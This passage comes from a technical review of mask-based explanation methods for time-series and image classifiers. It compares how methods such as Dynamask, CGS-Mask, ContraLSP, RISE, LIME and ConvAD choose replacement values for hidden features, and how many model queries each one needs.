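Crabbé and van der Schaar also noticed that the masks concentrated on the later hours. They attribute this to the network, since recurrent networks have a short memory and this one makes its prediction after the last hour. A doctor shouldn't conclude from such a mask that a patient's first day was medically unimportant.

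### Other data

Dynamask has done worse in later comparisons. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports the following AUPRC values for two artificial datasets and one of heart recordings:

| Data | Dynamask | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.220 | 0.752 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.442 | 0.576 |
| ECG | 0.328 | 0.418 |

On SeqComb-UV, Dynamask had higher precision, 0.878 against 0.816, but lower recall, 0.103 against 0.287. It was usually right about the inputs it marked, but it marked very few. The preservation game may partly explain the low recall. If a short piece of a pattern is enough to preserve the prediction, the smallest mask leaves out the rest, which counts as missed when the whole pattern is considered relevant.

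*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines whether these methods can recover which variables influence which in a forecasting problem. Dynamask is one of the three methods that come closest to meeting the paper's conditions, because the values it substitutes stay close to the local values of the series. But the paper finds all three "only partially reliable" in practice.

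### Strips of consecutive hours

The jump penalty makes a mask more likely to mark connected stretches, but doesn't guarantee it. CGS-Mask, the method of Lu and colleagues, builds every mask from strips, each covering several consecutive time steps of one variable, such as heart rate from hour 30 to hour 34. Every mask value is 0 or 1, so there are no intermediate values to interpret.

The search is a deletion game, meaning it looks for the strips whose replacement changes the output most. The user sets the number of strips and the range of their lengths, and these settings take the place of an area penalty. For the mortality model, Lu and colleagues used 35 strips of 2 to 6 hours, which covered 149 readings.

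Because a strip is either present or absent, the search can't improve a mask by small nudges. Lu and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 masks on a 10 by 10 grid. In each round, a mask may do one of three things:

- combine its strips with those of a neighbour on the grid that changes the output at least as much
- exchange one strip for a new random one
- shift one strip earlier or later

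The last step helps when a strip has the right variable and length but starts a few hours too early. After 100 to 500 rounds, the mask that changes the output most becomes the explanation.

One replacement value that Lu and colleagues propose is an average of the readings on both sides of the hidden reading, excluding the hidden reading itself. Of the three replacements in the trading example, only this one removes the peak and leads to "wait". If a strip hides several hours, however, the average for one hour can still include other hidden readings.

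On known functions like those of 2021, CGS-Mask had a recall of 0.81 when few variables were relevant and 0.82 when few time steps were, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for Dynamask. With strips of length 1, which are just single readings, CGS-Mask still had recalls of 0.75 and 0.76, so most of the improvement came from other differences, such as the search or the deletion objective. Lu and colleagues chose strip lengths separately for each dataset, 6 to 10 steps where the relevant stretches were long and 3 to 5 where they were short, but a user with a new model wouldn't know which length to choose.

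The clearest effect of the strips is that they make the masks simpler, with fewer jumps. In Lu and colleagues' test on the mortality model, the number of jumps fell from 83 with single readings to 46 with strips, while the masks' effect on the prediction barely changed.

They also asked 254 people aged 5 to 83 to rank masks from six methods by how well the masks helped tell important regions from unimportant ones. Of these people, 168 ranked CGS-Mask first, and its average rank was 1.86, compared with 2.56 for Dynamask. Among 54 people with medical backgrounds, 42.6% preferred CGS-Mask, which was the largest share for any method but not a majority.

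In a second task, people had to find the most important variable in a small grid, meaning the row with the highest total score. When the scores were zeros and ones, they took 6.3 seconds on average and 85.4% answered correctly. When the scores were decimals, they took 19.2 seconds and only 40.6% answered correctly. This is hardly surprising, since ones are easier to add up than decimals, but it matters if a nurse has to read a mask quickly. The study measured only how easily people could read the masks, so a binary mask with strips in the wrong places could have done equally well.

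### Measurements that nobody took

The methods so far assume a value for every variable at every time step, but hospital records have gaps. A monitor may record heart rate continuously, but a lactate value exists only if somebody ordered a blood test. The mortality data have an entry for each hour only because Tonekaboni and colleagues filled in the missing values.

Moebus, Braun and Holz (2025), in *Contimask*, study models that take irregular records directly. They adapt existing mask methods to continuous time and show under what conditions they still work. Their main objection is that the existing methods ignore when measurements were taken and which ones are missing. Doctors tend to order a test because they are worried, so the fact that a test was done can be informative whatever its result.

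Suppose a risk model adds 2 points whenever someone has measured a patient's lactate in the past six hours, whatever the result is. Replacing a high lactate value with a normal one leaves the score unchanged, because the record still contains a measurement. A mask based on such replacements would show lactate as irrelevant. Only removing the measurement would lower the score by 2 points and show that the model depends on whether lactate was measured.

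Removing a measurement doesn't fit the blending formula, because a record can't contain half a measurement. There is therefore no gradient to follow from "measured" to "not measured", so Moebus and colleagues use neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by random variation and selection. Contimask can thus simulate that parts of the data were never observed.

Contimask was tested on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from real records in which 90% of the data were missing. It showed how structural differences in the records can bias the model. Detecting this bias is valuable because a model that has learned the habits of one hospital's staff may fail at another where doctors order tests differently.

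### Time steps, frequencies and forecasts

Several methods from 2026 change what a mask value refers to. *CoLaX* (2026) uses one value per time step and applies it to all variables. For the mortality model, this would reduce the mask from 1,488 values to 48. The result could show that the last six hours mattered, but not whether heart rate or lactate was responsible. Each mask value is either 0 or 1. The importance scores come from Shapley values for whole segments of the series, so the method avoids some of the arbitrary choices between interchangeable pieces of evidence that come with using a single small mask.

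CoLaX fills hidden stretches by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line across the gap. In the earlier heart-rate series of 80, 82, 120, 84 and 84, hiding the middle three hours would give 81, 82 and 83. The centred moving average left a plateau of about 95. Interpolation removes the spike completely, but the replacement depends on where the hidden stretch begins and ends. This breaks the rule in the 2021 definition that each perturbed value may depend on only one mask value.

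A mask over time is also poorly suited to a model that responds to a particular frequency. Suppose a classifier recognises a worn motor by a faint 50-hertz hum throughout a recording. Any short stretch may contain enough of the hum to preserve the prediction, so a small mask could mark one second almost arbitrarily. XACT, the method in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), instead learns a mask over combinations of time and frequency. It could mark the 50-hertz band and hide the other sounds at the same moment.

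*Beyond Sufficiency* instead trains a second network to produce the mask. This network takes in a series and outputs a probability for each entry of the mask. During training, random draws with these probabilities decide which entries to keep. A value of 0.7 is therefore the probability of keeping an entry, not a proportion in a blend.

For forecasting models, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) adapts Dynamask by minimising the squared error over all future time steps and predicted variables. The paper describes Dynamask as a method published for classification, but Crabbé and van der Schaar had already included this error for regression and used it in their first experiment. The paper also points out that masks fitted to one input at a time are almost certain to do well on tests of how closely they preserve the forecast, because they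 are optimised to preserve it.

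## What should take the place of a hidden feature?

In the trading example, hiding one price led to three different recommendations, depending on which number replaced it. Every mask has this problem, because the model's output depends on both the loss of the original feature and the value that replaces it. Ideally the replacement would carry no information, so that any change in the output came only from the loss, but in general no such value exists.

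### No value is neutral

Zero is the most common choice. In raw units, a heart rate of zero means that the heart has stopped, which is very strong evidence of death. On standardised data, zero is the average, which is also evidence because it suggests that the patient isn't in danger.

Suppose heart rate and lactate are both normal, so the alarm that sounds when either is high stays off. If hiding a reading replaces it with a normal one, the alarm stays off even when we hide both. The smallest mask that preserves the prediction is therefore empty, although the alarm is off only because both readings are normal. The same can happen with the mortality model. If a record of average values already gives a low risk, an empty mask preserves a low-risk patient's prediction and explains nothing about it.

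Blending the original value with the replacement causes further problems. If a record codes blood groups as 1 to 4, an equal mix of groups 1 and 3 gives group 2, which is neither the original nor the replacement. Other blends don't correspond to any real case. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

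### Black patches in photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how an image classifier reacts to such inputs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked some of them out and ran a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the result. Scattered black squares make a photograph look a little like a crossword, and for a picture of a flatworm, the network's answer changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black.

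Jain and colleagues repeated this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The original predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes, but blacking out a random half of the patches shifted them towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With only a quarter of the picture hidden, the predictions that changed already had little connection in meaning with the original ones. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't be the main reason for the changes.

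Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, which can leave patches out without replacing them. The transformer kept its prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing, and when its answer did change, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. A second experiment, which separates the two better, trained another ResNet on pictures with half of the patches blacked out. Its predictions were much more stable, so the first ResNet's unfamiliarity with black patches had caused much of the original damage.

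The fill colour also matters. LIME, an explanation method, hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the regions agreed little more than randomly chosen ones would. A smooth mask over a blurred picture looks less like a crossword than scattered black squares do, so it may distort the prediction less, although classifiers aren't usually trained on partly blurred photographs either.

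### Missing words

Removing something from a text seems easier, since one can simply delete a word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested whether this works. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging how one sentence relates to another, and deciding whether a phrase from a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, in five ways:

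- blocking the model's attention to the word
- replacing the word with a special placeholder
- deleting the word and closing the gap
- replacing the list of numbers that represents the word with zeros
- averaging the predictions over words that a second language model fills in

Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy comes from the method. Blocking attention and using the placeholder worked best. On film reviews, using zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the placeholder for BERT, and deleting the words and closing the gap was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Filling in words with a second model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

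Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how closely the altered texts resemble the model's training data. This measure is doubtful when a second model fills in the hidden words. If the second model turns "a dull film" into "a brilliant film", the phrase is natural but the classifier will get the original label wrong. With a perfect classifier and a perfect filling model, averaging over all possible words would give the best guess that the remaining words allow. The low accuracy shows that something in this process worked badly, but not that the altered texts were unlike the classifier's training data.

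Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On these inputs, the output also depends on the random weights that training started from, and on settings that nobody chose for their effect on explanations. Another common objection is that we can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, because replacing the features is what changed its output, whatever the input looked like.

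For example, a classifier might learn from a dictionary whether single words are positive or negative. Hiding an input's only word leaves just the placeholder, which never appeared in the training data. The classifier's output for the placeholder is therefore largely an accident of its starting weights and settings, yet every importance score depends on that output.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to know what a model will do when a sensor fails needs the model's actual response, however arbitrary, but someone who wants to know which patterns the model has learned needs a different replacement or a different model.

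Hase and colleagues suggest training the model on incomplete texts too. They add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the four removal methods they retested.

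The retrained models also show how a search can exploit unfamiliar inputs. On the sentence-pair task, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set that best preserved the prediction. Compared with the full text, the best sets gave an average confidence 1.5 points higher for ordinary models but 15.4 points lower for retrained ones. The difference was small on the other datasets, but on all of them retraining reduced the drop in confidence from deleting words, by up to 24 points. A small set of words may therefore look sufficient or necessary partly because of how the model responds to gaps. Retraining can't fix this for a model already in use, because it produces a new model with its own explanations.

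### Fixed values, random draws and conditional draws

Covert and colleagues sort the ways of removing features by where the hidden values come from. Let x_S be the features that we keep and X_H the hidden ones. Three common choices are:

- **A fixed value:** f(x_S, r), where r is the same constant in every case.
- **A draw from the data:** the average of f(x_S, X_H) when X_H comes from randomly chosen cases, whatever the value of x_S.
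- **A conditional draw:** the average of f(x_S, X_H) when X_H comes only from cases that share the same x_S.

Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is 90 and we hide the diastolic pressure, which is always the lower of the two. We could replace it with a fixed value, which might be the population average of 75. A random draw from all patients might give 110, which is impossible with a systolic pressure of 90. A conditional draw would use only patients whose systolic pressure is 90, and might give 60.

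Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional draws are consistent with the axioms of probability. If f gives the probability of death for a full record, averaging f over these draws gives the probability of death given only the readings we keep. If we instead replace the hidden readings with a fixed value, the output generally isn't the probability of anything. They also prove that several other choices approximate the conditional average.

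In practice, we rarely know the conditional distribution. No two patients share the same 1,000 readings, so we can't look up how the remaining 488 vary. One solution is to train a generative model to produce plausible values. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use one to fill in the hidden part of a picture so that it matches the rest, and search for the regions whose replacement changes the classifier's decision most. They report more compact masks with fewer artefacts than earlier methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* applies the same idea to both games, filling in the missing part of either the kept picture or the deleted one before the classifier receives it.

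Filling in hidden features with a generative model introduces the model's own errors. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) object in *Activation-Deactivation* that it adds another black box to the explanation. If the classifier's output changes, the cause may be an odd replacement from the generator rather than the loss of the hidden feature.

### Two identical readings

Suppose that a record contains two readings, x₁ and x₂, which are the same for every patient and average 0. The model uses only the first:

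f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

For a patient whose readings are both 3, the output is 3. The table shows the average output when we hide one or both readings.

| Readings kept | Fixed value of 0 | Draw from the data | Conditional draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only x₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only x₂, a conditional draw restores x₁, because x₂ = 3 implies x₁ = 3. The prediction doesn't change, so marking only x₂ is just as good as marking only x₁, and the preservation game can mark a feature that the model never uses. The deletion game always marks x₂ along with x₁, because if only x₁ were hidden, a conditional draw would restore it from x₂. With a fixed value, both games correctly mark only x₁.

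This problem could arise in the hospital data, where conditional draws could move a mark from one hour to another because of the copied laboratory values. If x₂ were a patient's ethnicity and x₁ something closely correlated with it, the mask could wrongly suggest that the model used ethnicity.

Fixed values avoid this error, but at the price of unnatural inputs. Keeping only x₁ gives the record (3, 0), which no patient has. This is harmless for f because f ignores x₂, but consider a second model:

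g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10 · (x₁ − x₂)²

The two readings are equal on every real record, so g gives the same output as f. However, g(3, 0) is 93 and g(0, 3) is 90, so with fixed values a mask of zeros and ones has to keep both readings to reproduce the output of 3. This is due to a term that never affects a real patient. Conditional draws give the same results for g as for f, since they only produce records with equal readings.

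For the same reason, conditional draws can't distinguish a model that uses x₁ from one that uses x₂. They show which information in the record supports the prediction, regardless of which input the model takes it from. Fixed values show which inputs the model responds to, including responses that real data would never trigger. To audit whether a model uses ethnicity, I would use fixed values and accept the unnatural inputs, because conditional draws can give the wrong answer even when the generator is perfect.

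### A replacement that learns from the whole series

Enguehard argues that fixed replacements work poorly for time series, because the relevant context may be far away. His example is a series with regular spikes followed by a larger one. The third spike is probably unimportant, because it fits the regular pattern. But blurring it or replacing it with an average leaves a gap, which may change the output and make the spike look important. Another spike would be a better replacement than a local average, which can't reproduce the pattern.

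He therefore trains a network to produce the replacements at the same time as the mask:

Φ(x, m) = m · x + (1 − m) · NN(x)

Here NN is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which in the main version reads the series in both directions. Enguehard also considered letting a network produce the whole perturbed series without a mask, but that network could move all the useful information into a small part of the series and make that part look important.

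Keeping the mask isn't enough by itself. If the network learns to copy its input, then NN(x) = x, and the perturbed series is the same as the original even when every mask value is 0. An empty mask would then preserve the prediction perfectly. To prevent this, Enguehard adds a penalty on the size of the replacements:

λ₁ · Σ |m| + λ₂ · Σ |NN(x)| + L(f(x), f(Φ(x, m)))

The first term favours a small mask, and the second pulls the replacements towards zero. The third term, L, penalises any difference between the original and new predictions. Both weights are 1 in his main experiments. On the artificial series with a hidden state, reducing λ₂ from 1 to 0.1 lowered recall from 0.75 to 0.08, as one would expect if the network had begun to copy its input.

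However, this penalty works against his own example. If the model needs a spike 3 standard deviations high, producing it with the network adds 3 to the objective at that time step, while keeping the original adds only 1, so the search would do better to mark the spike. For a reading 0.5 standard deviations from the average, copying it adds 0.5 and keeping it adds 1, so the search would do better to leave it unmarked, even if the prediction depends on it. A real network can't choose each replacement freely, so actual masks may differ, but the objective favours marking extreme readings. With λ₂ at 10, copying and keeping add equal amounts at 0.1 standard deviations. Fewer important readings would then go unmarked, but producing a spike would add even more to the objective.

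### Did learning the replacement help?

Enguehard tested the method on a mortality model. He replaced the 20% of readings that each method ranked highest and measured the cross-entropy between the original and new predictions, where a higher value means a larger change. The last three rows of the table use the new objective.

| Replacement during the search | Test with zeros | Test with the patient's average |
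|---|---|---|
| Dynamask: patient's average | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| New objective: zero | 0.305 | 0.116 |
| New objective: GRU, both directions | 0.318 | 0.118 |
| New objective: GRU, forwards only | 0.344 | 0.122 |

The paper's comparison of replacements lists the values from the test with zeros under the label of a different measure. Two column labels were evidently swapped, because the main results give 0.318 as the cross-entropy of the same method.

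In the test with zeros, plain zeros improved on Dynamask by 0.199 and the main version of the learned replacement improved on it by 0.212, so about 94% of the gain didn't need a learned replacement. The remaining 0.013 is much smaller than the learned version's standard deviation of 0.057 over five parts of the data. The forwards-only network did better and varied less, so learning may have helped a little there, though zeros alone achieved 84% of its gain over Dynamask.

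Enguehard concludes that learned replacements are better than fixed ones, which is a much stronger claim than these results support. His explanation for the success of zeros is more convincing. Many readings vary little during a patient's stay, so replacing them with the patient's own average keeps most of the information in them, while replacing them with zero, the average over all patients, removes it.

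That may not be the whole explanation, because the new method also changed the objective, using a weighted penalty where Dynamask fixes the mask's area. The table doesn't separate the effect of this change from that of using zeros. The replacement used in the test can't explain the whole difference either, since the new method with zeros also beat Dynamask when the test used the patient's own average, which Dynamask had used in its search.

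The penalty weights had a larger effect than the choice between zeros and a network. Depending on the weights, the learned method's cross-entropy in the test with zeros ranged from 0.160 to 0.542, with the highest value at λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 100. But on the artificial series, where we know which entries determine the labels, those same weights gave a precision of only 0.49, compared with 0.89 when both weights were 1. So the weights that change the prediction most do not necessarily mark the right features.

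### Replacements from a contrasting group

A learned replacement can also reveal what it is supposed to hide. Enguehard's network takes the complete series as input, including the values that the mask hides, so it can pass some information about them to the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, raise this objection to both learned replacements and blur. They also object to zeros and averages, which can give a series a shape that no real one has. In their illustration, the series of both classes move away from zero in the middle, so replacing the middle with zeros would produce a series unlike either class.

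Their method, ContraLSP, trains a network to produce replacements that resemble a different group of series. It first produces a replacement for every series and divides these replacements into two groups by similarity. For each one, it then calculates the average distance to some nearby members of its own group, D_own, and to some random members of the other group, D_other. The network minimises

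max(0, D_other − D_own − b) + Σ |replacement|

with b = 1. Liu and colleagues say that D_other should be smaller than D_own by the margin b. The printed formula doesn't require this, since its first term is already zero when D_other is larger than D_own by up to 1. To enforce the margin, b would need a plus sign, so this is probably a misprint.

This idea works well for the alarm that stays off. If the replacements come from patients whose heart rate and lactate are both high, hiding either normal reading sets the alarm off. The preservation mask then has to keep both readings, whereas it was empty with normal replacements. But high readings aren't neutral, and the mask now explains why the alarm stayed off for this patient and not for those others. ContraLSP also forms its groups without using the model's predictions, so the prediction for the other group won't always be different.

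ContraLSP changes the mask too, adding random noise to each value during the search and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Its penalty is the probability that each value is above zero, which favours a few large values over many small ones. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on both artificial and real data. In one of their tests on a known function, Enguehard's method had a recall of 0.88 and Dynamask 0.67. But this kind of recall is also higher when mask values are close to 1, so it is weak evidence of which replacement is better.

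### Hiding only a few candidates

*CoLaX*, which fills gaps with straight lines, differs from these methods mainly in how it selects the stretches to hide. It learns a set of short patterns and a summary of the whole series, then uses the summary to weight each pattern by its importance in that series. The summary provides context, since a sudden rise in heart rate, for example, may be normal during exercise but a warning sign at rest. The stretches that match important patterns become candidates for hiding.

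The method hides only candidates and leaves the rest of the series unchanged. The altered series therefore stays closer to the original than in a preservation game, which may replace nearly the whole series. But any stretch outside the candidates gets an importance of zero, even if the classifier depends on it.

On an artificial dataset in which the same pattern appears in different contexts, CoLaX reached an AUPRC of 0.933, which fell to 0.290 without the summary of the whole series. On heart recordings its AUPRC was 0.741, compared with 0.723 for the next-best method, ShapeX, although ShapeX had higher precision and recall averaged over all cut-offs. The large drop on the artificial data shows that the choice of candidates can greatly affect the results, even when the replacement is just a straight line.

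### Masking inside the model

Some models don't need a replacement. A transformer accepts a picture with missing patches, and Contimask removes measurements from irregular hospital records. A convolutional network needs a complete picture, but one can mask its internal activations instead of the pixels. Fong and colleagues did this in 2019 with one mask value for each channel, which is the grid of responses to one learned pattern. Such a mask shows which patterns the prediction depends on, but not where they are in the picture.

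Chanchal and colleagues mask activations by position, so their explanations still refer to parts of the picture. They use a picture of an ibex to show why this might be useful. For each of four fill values, they found a minimal set of pixels that the network still classified as "ibex", but none of the four sets included any part of the animal. Across their tests, no fill value was consistently best, even for a single model.

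Their method for convolutional networks, ConvAD, begins with a mask of zeros and ones. Each activation in such a network depends on a small window of the layer before it. ConvAD sets the activation to zero unless the share of the window that the mask keeps is above a threshold τ. The activations that remain form the mask for the next layer. If the original mask keeps every pixel, the output is identical to the unmodified network's.

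A window at the edge of the mask contains both kept and hidden positions, and ConvAD can't separate their effects. In the experiments τ is 0, so these activations stay on. If we keep one pixel in a row and the windows are three positions wide, three activations stay on after one layer and five after two, so the active region spreads into the area we meant to hide. Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge this leakage. A higher τ would switch off more of these activations but also lose some of what we meant to keep.

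ConvAD was tested with three networks and 150 pictures from each of three datasets. Each explanation was pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds to check whether the network still gave the same label. On average, ConvAD's explanations did 30 to 40% better than those from other methods. When they were pasted onto other photographs, only about 20% kept their label, even among explanations that had preserved at least 90% of the original confidence. ConvAD also picked out different regions from those found using fill values. On a scale where 1 means identical, its explanations overlapped with the fill-value explanations by at most 0.47, while the fill-value explanations overlapped with one another by 0.56 to 0.78.

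ConvAD still uses a fixed replacement, an activation of zero inside the network, although Chanchal and colleagues say that it keeps the remaining features in distribution. Zero may be a better default than a black pixel, since it often means that a pattern is absent. But later layers may never have received a large block of zeros next to normal activations, so their response could be as arbitrary as a response to black patches. ConvAD also works only for convolutional networks, and the user must be able to modify their internal calculations.

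## What access to the model does a mask need, and what does it cost?

Unlike ConvAD, the mask searches of Fong and Vedaldi and of Crabbé and van der Schaar don't change the model's internal calculations, but they still need its gradients. Fong and Vedaldi use "model-agnostic" to mean that their method works with any architecture, not with any kind of access. A hospital that rents a risk model over the internet sends a record and receives only a probability, not the gradients these searches need.

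One backward pass through the mortality model gives the derivatives with respect to all 1,488 mask values. If we can see only the model's outputs, we can estimate the same derivatives by nudging each value in turn, but each step then takes 1,489 runs of the model, and a search of a thousand steps takes about 1.5 million. Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient even with full access, because their output changes in jumps and the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

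### Averaging random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid the search altogether. Their method tries thousands of random masks on a picture and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class score high:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 zeros and ones, each with probability ½.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, with gradual transitions between cells, and cut out a picture-sized window at a random position.
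3. Multiply the picture by this mask, run the model and record the class score.
4. After N masks, calculate the importance of each pixel u:

S(u) = 1 / (E[M] · N) · Σ f(x · Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u)

Here Mᵢ is the i-th mask and E[M] is the average mask value, which is ½. As in the 2017 search, the coarse grid is meant to avoid the adversarial patterns that masking pixels independently could produce. It also leaves far fewer possible masks to sample from. Covert and colleagues point out that if the masks contained only zeros and ones, S(u) would estimate the average score over all masks that keep pixel u.

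Suppose a model has four features, A to D, which add 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to its output when we keep them. We try four masks:

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and D | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.4 |
| C and D | 0.1 |

With N = 4 and E[M] = ½, the formula divides each sum by 2. Feature A gets (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, B gets 0.60, C gets 0.25 and D gets 0.30. The model ignores D, but D ranks above C because it happened to share a mask with A. Using all 16 possible masks gives A 0.70, B 0.60, C 0.50 and D 0.45, which is the right order.

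The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, both image classifiers. Some of their maps are still noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

RISE gives an ignored feature the average output over all masks, not zero, which is why D's value is 0.45. A RISE value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other features' values.

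Unlike an optimised mask, RISE does not provide a tested set of features. An extremal mask comes with a model run in which the marked part alone reached the threshold. RISE produces a ranking, so someone still has to choose a cut-off and run the model on the result. Its own runs provide little evidence about small regions, because each mask keeps about half of the picture. A random grid has about a 1 in 260 million chance of keeping 5 or fewer of its 49 cells.

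RISE can also use the same masked pictures to produce a map for every class, because a classifier returns the scores for all its classes at once. A search has to start again for each class. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, perhaps because the training pictures contained few black sheep. The method works for any model that returns a score, and Petsiuk and colleagues also applied it to single words in captions that a network generates for pictures.

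### Fitting a linear model to the outputs

LIME and KernelSHAP use random masks too, but they analyse the outputs differently. Both keep or hide whole features, run the model on each perturbed input and fit a linear formula to the results:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if the mask hides it, and the coefficient φᵢ is the feature's importance. LIME typically uses a sparse regression, which sets most coefficients to zero. KernelSHAP weights the masks so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

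For the four-feature model, five runs are enough to find every coefficient exactly, one with everything hidden and one with each feature kept alone. RISE would still be noisy after five runs, because it doesn't correct for which features happened to appear together. With unlimited masks, and an independent ½ chance of keeping each feature, RISE and unweighted regression rank the features identically, because a feature's RISE value equals the average output plus half its regression coefficient. In the example, the average output is 0.45, so A gets 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

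A linear formula can't represent combinations of readings, so the regression, like the Shapley values, gives heart rate and lactate ½ each under both the OR and the AND rule. RISE gives each of them 1 under the OR rule and ½ under the AND rule, and gives a reading that the alarm ignores 0.75 and 0.25. These raw values differ between the rules, but a colour map usually runs from the lowest value to the highest, which makes the two results look the same. The preservation and deletion games distinguish the rules directly.

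LIME also needs an image to be divided into regions beforehand. Fong and Vedaldi call the resulting maps coarse, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that the regions may not match the parts of the image that affect the model's prediction. Optimisation can shape a mask without preset regions, though the mask's smoothness limits how detailed its outline can be.

### Searching with outputs alone

A mask search can also keep its objective and optimize it without gradients. CGS-Mask does this with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's output for each candidate mask. When the algorithm combines two masks, it takes each strip of the new mask from one of the parents, with a probability proportional to that parent's effect on the prediction. If hiding one parent's strips has an effect of 0.09 and hiding the other's has an effect of 0.03, about three quarters of the strips come from the first.

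Lu and colleagues report that, on the mortality model, the effect of the best mask rose from 0.003 among the random starting masks to 0.081 after 40 rounds and 0.125 after 90, then stayed there for the last ten. They take this as clear evidence of convergence. The search did make progress and then stop, but a population of similar masks can also stop improving at a local optimum.

In the test that replaced each method's top 10% of readings, CGS-Mask did best even though it uses no gradients. It reached a cross-entropy of 0.084, against 0.072 for Dynamask and 0.033 for RISE. CGS-Mask searches for exactly the effect that this test measures, whereas RISE scores each reading by its average over many combinations and doesn't search for the best one. But CGS-Mask has to test many candidate masks. With 100 masks and 100 rounds, one explanation takes about 10,000 model runs, and the artificial datasets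 needed 500 rounds. Because the number of strips is fixed, the search also can't determine how much of the record matters.

### Counting model runs

| Method | What the model must supply | Runs for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | Gradients | 300 |
| Fong and colleagues | Gradients | 1,600 per area, 9,600 for six areas |
| LIME | Scores | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| RISE | Scores | 4,000 to 8,000 |
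| CGS-Mask | Scores | 10,000 to 50,000 |

Both figures for LIME come from papers on competing methods. Petsiuk and colleagues took 1,000 from LIME's published code, and Fong and Vedaldi give 5,000 when they argue that LIME takes much longer than their own 300 steps. That comparison understates the computation their gradient method needs, because each step includes a backward pass, which usually takes at least as much computation as the forward run. The steps also have to run in sequence, while LIME and RISE can draw all their masks beforehand and run them at the same time on many machines. CGS-Mask can run the 100 masks of a round at the same time, but it has to run the rounds in sequence.

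Methods that use gradients can also require a lot of computation. The 2019 method, with its six mask areas, needs more runs of the model than RISE, and each run takes more computation. For a test on photographs with labelled objects, Fong and colleagues combined masks of four areas, which took 6,400 steps for each class. The highest point of the resulting map lay inside the object more often than with RISE, but only by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points in four comparisons. Gradients therefore add little here for locating the most important region. Their advantage is that they produce an extremal mask with a stated area and threshold.

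The time per run matters as much as the number of runs. The mortality model is small, and CGS-Mask took an average of 5.3 seconds per patient on a computer with a modest graphics card, or about half a millisecond per run. Through a remote service that takes a tenth of a second per call, the same 10,000 runs would take about 17 minutes one after another, and the provider might charge for each of them.

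### How few queries could be enough?

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask whether a better algorithm could always reduce this number. They treat an explanation as a message that the model's outputs have to convey. Suppose that exactly k of d features matter and that every set of k features is equally likely beforehand. Identifying the right set then takes log₂ of the number of possible sets, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If each query, meaning one run on a masked input, conveys at most C bits, the number of queries T must satisfy

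T ≥ log₂(number of sets of k features out of d) / C ≈ (k / C) · log₂(d / k)

The main theorem covers the case below this limit, where an explanation requires more bits per query than C. The probability of identifying the wrong set is then at least 1 − e^(−AT), where A is a positive constant, so failure becomes almost certain as the problem and the number of queries grow together. This holds however the masks are chosen, even if the choices depend on earlier outputs, and however the results are analysed. A second theorem covers the case above the limit for a linear model with noise, where a procedure that tests every possible set finds the right one with a probability that approaches 1.

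To calculate C, Karakaya and Ercetin assume that the output is the sum of the kept features' contributions plus Gaussian noise. A query then conveys at most ½ · log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where σ² is the noise variance and V is the variance in the noise-free output due to our remaining uncertainty about the contributions.

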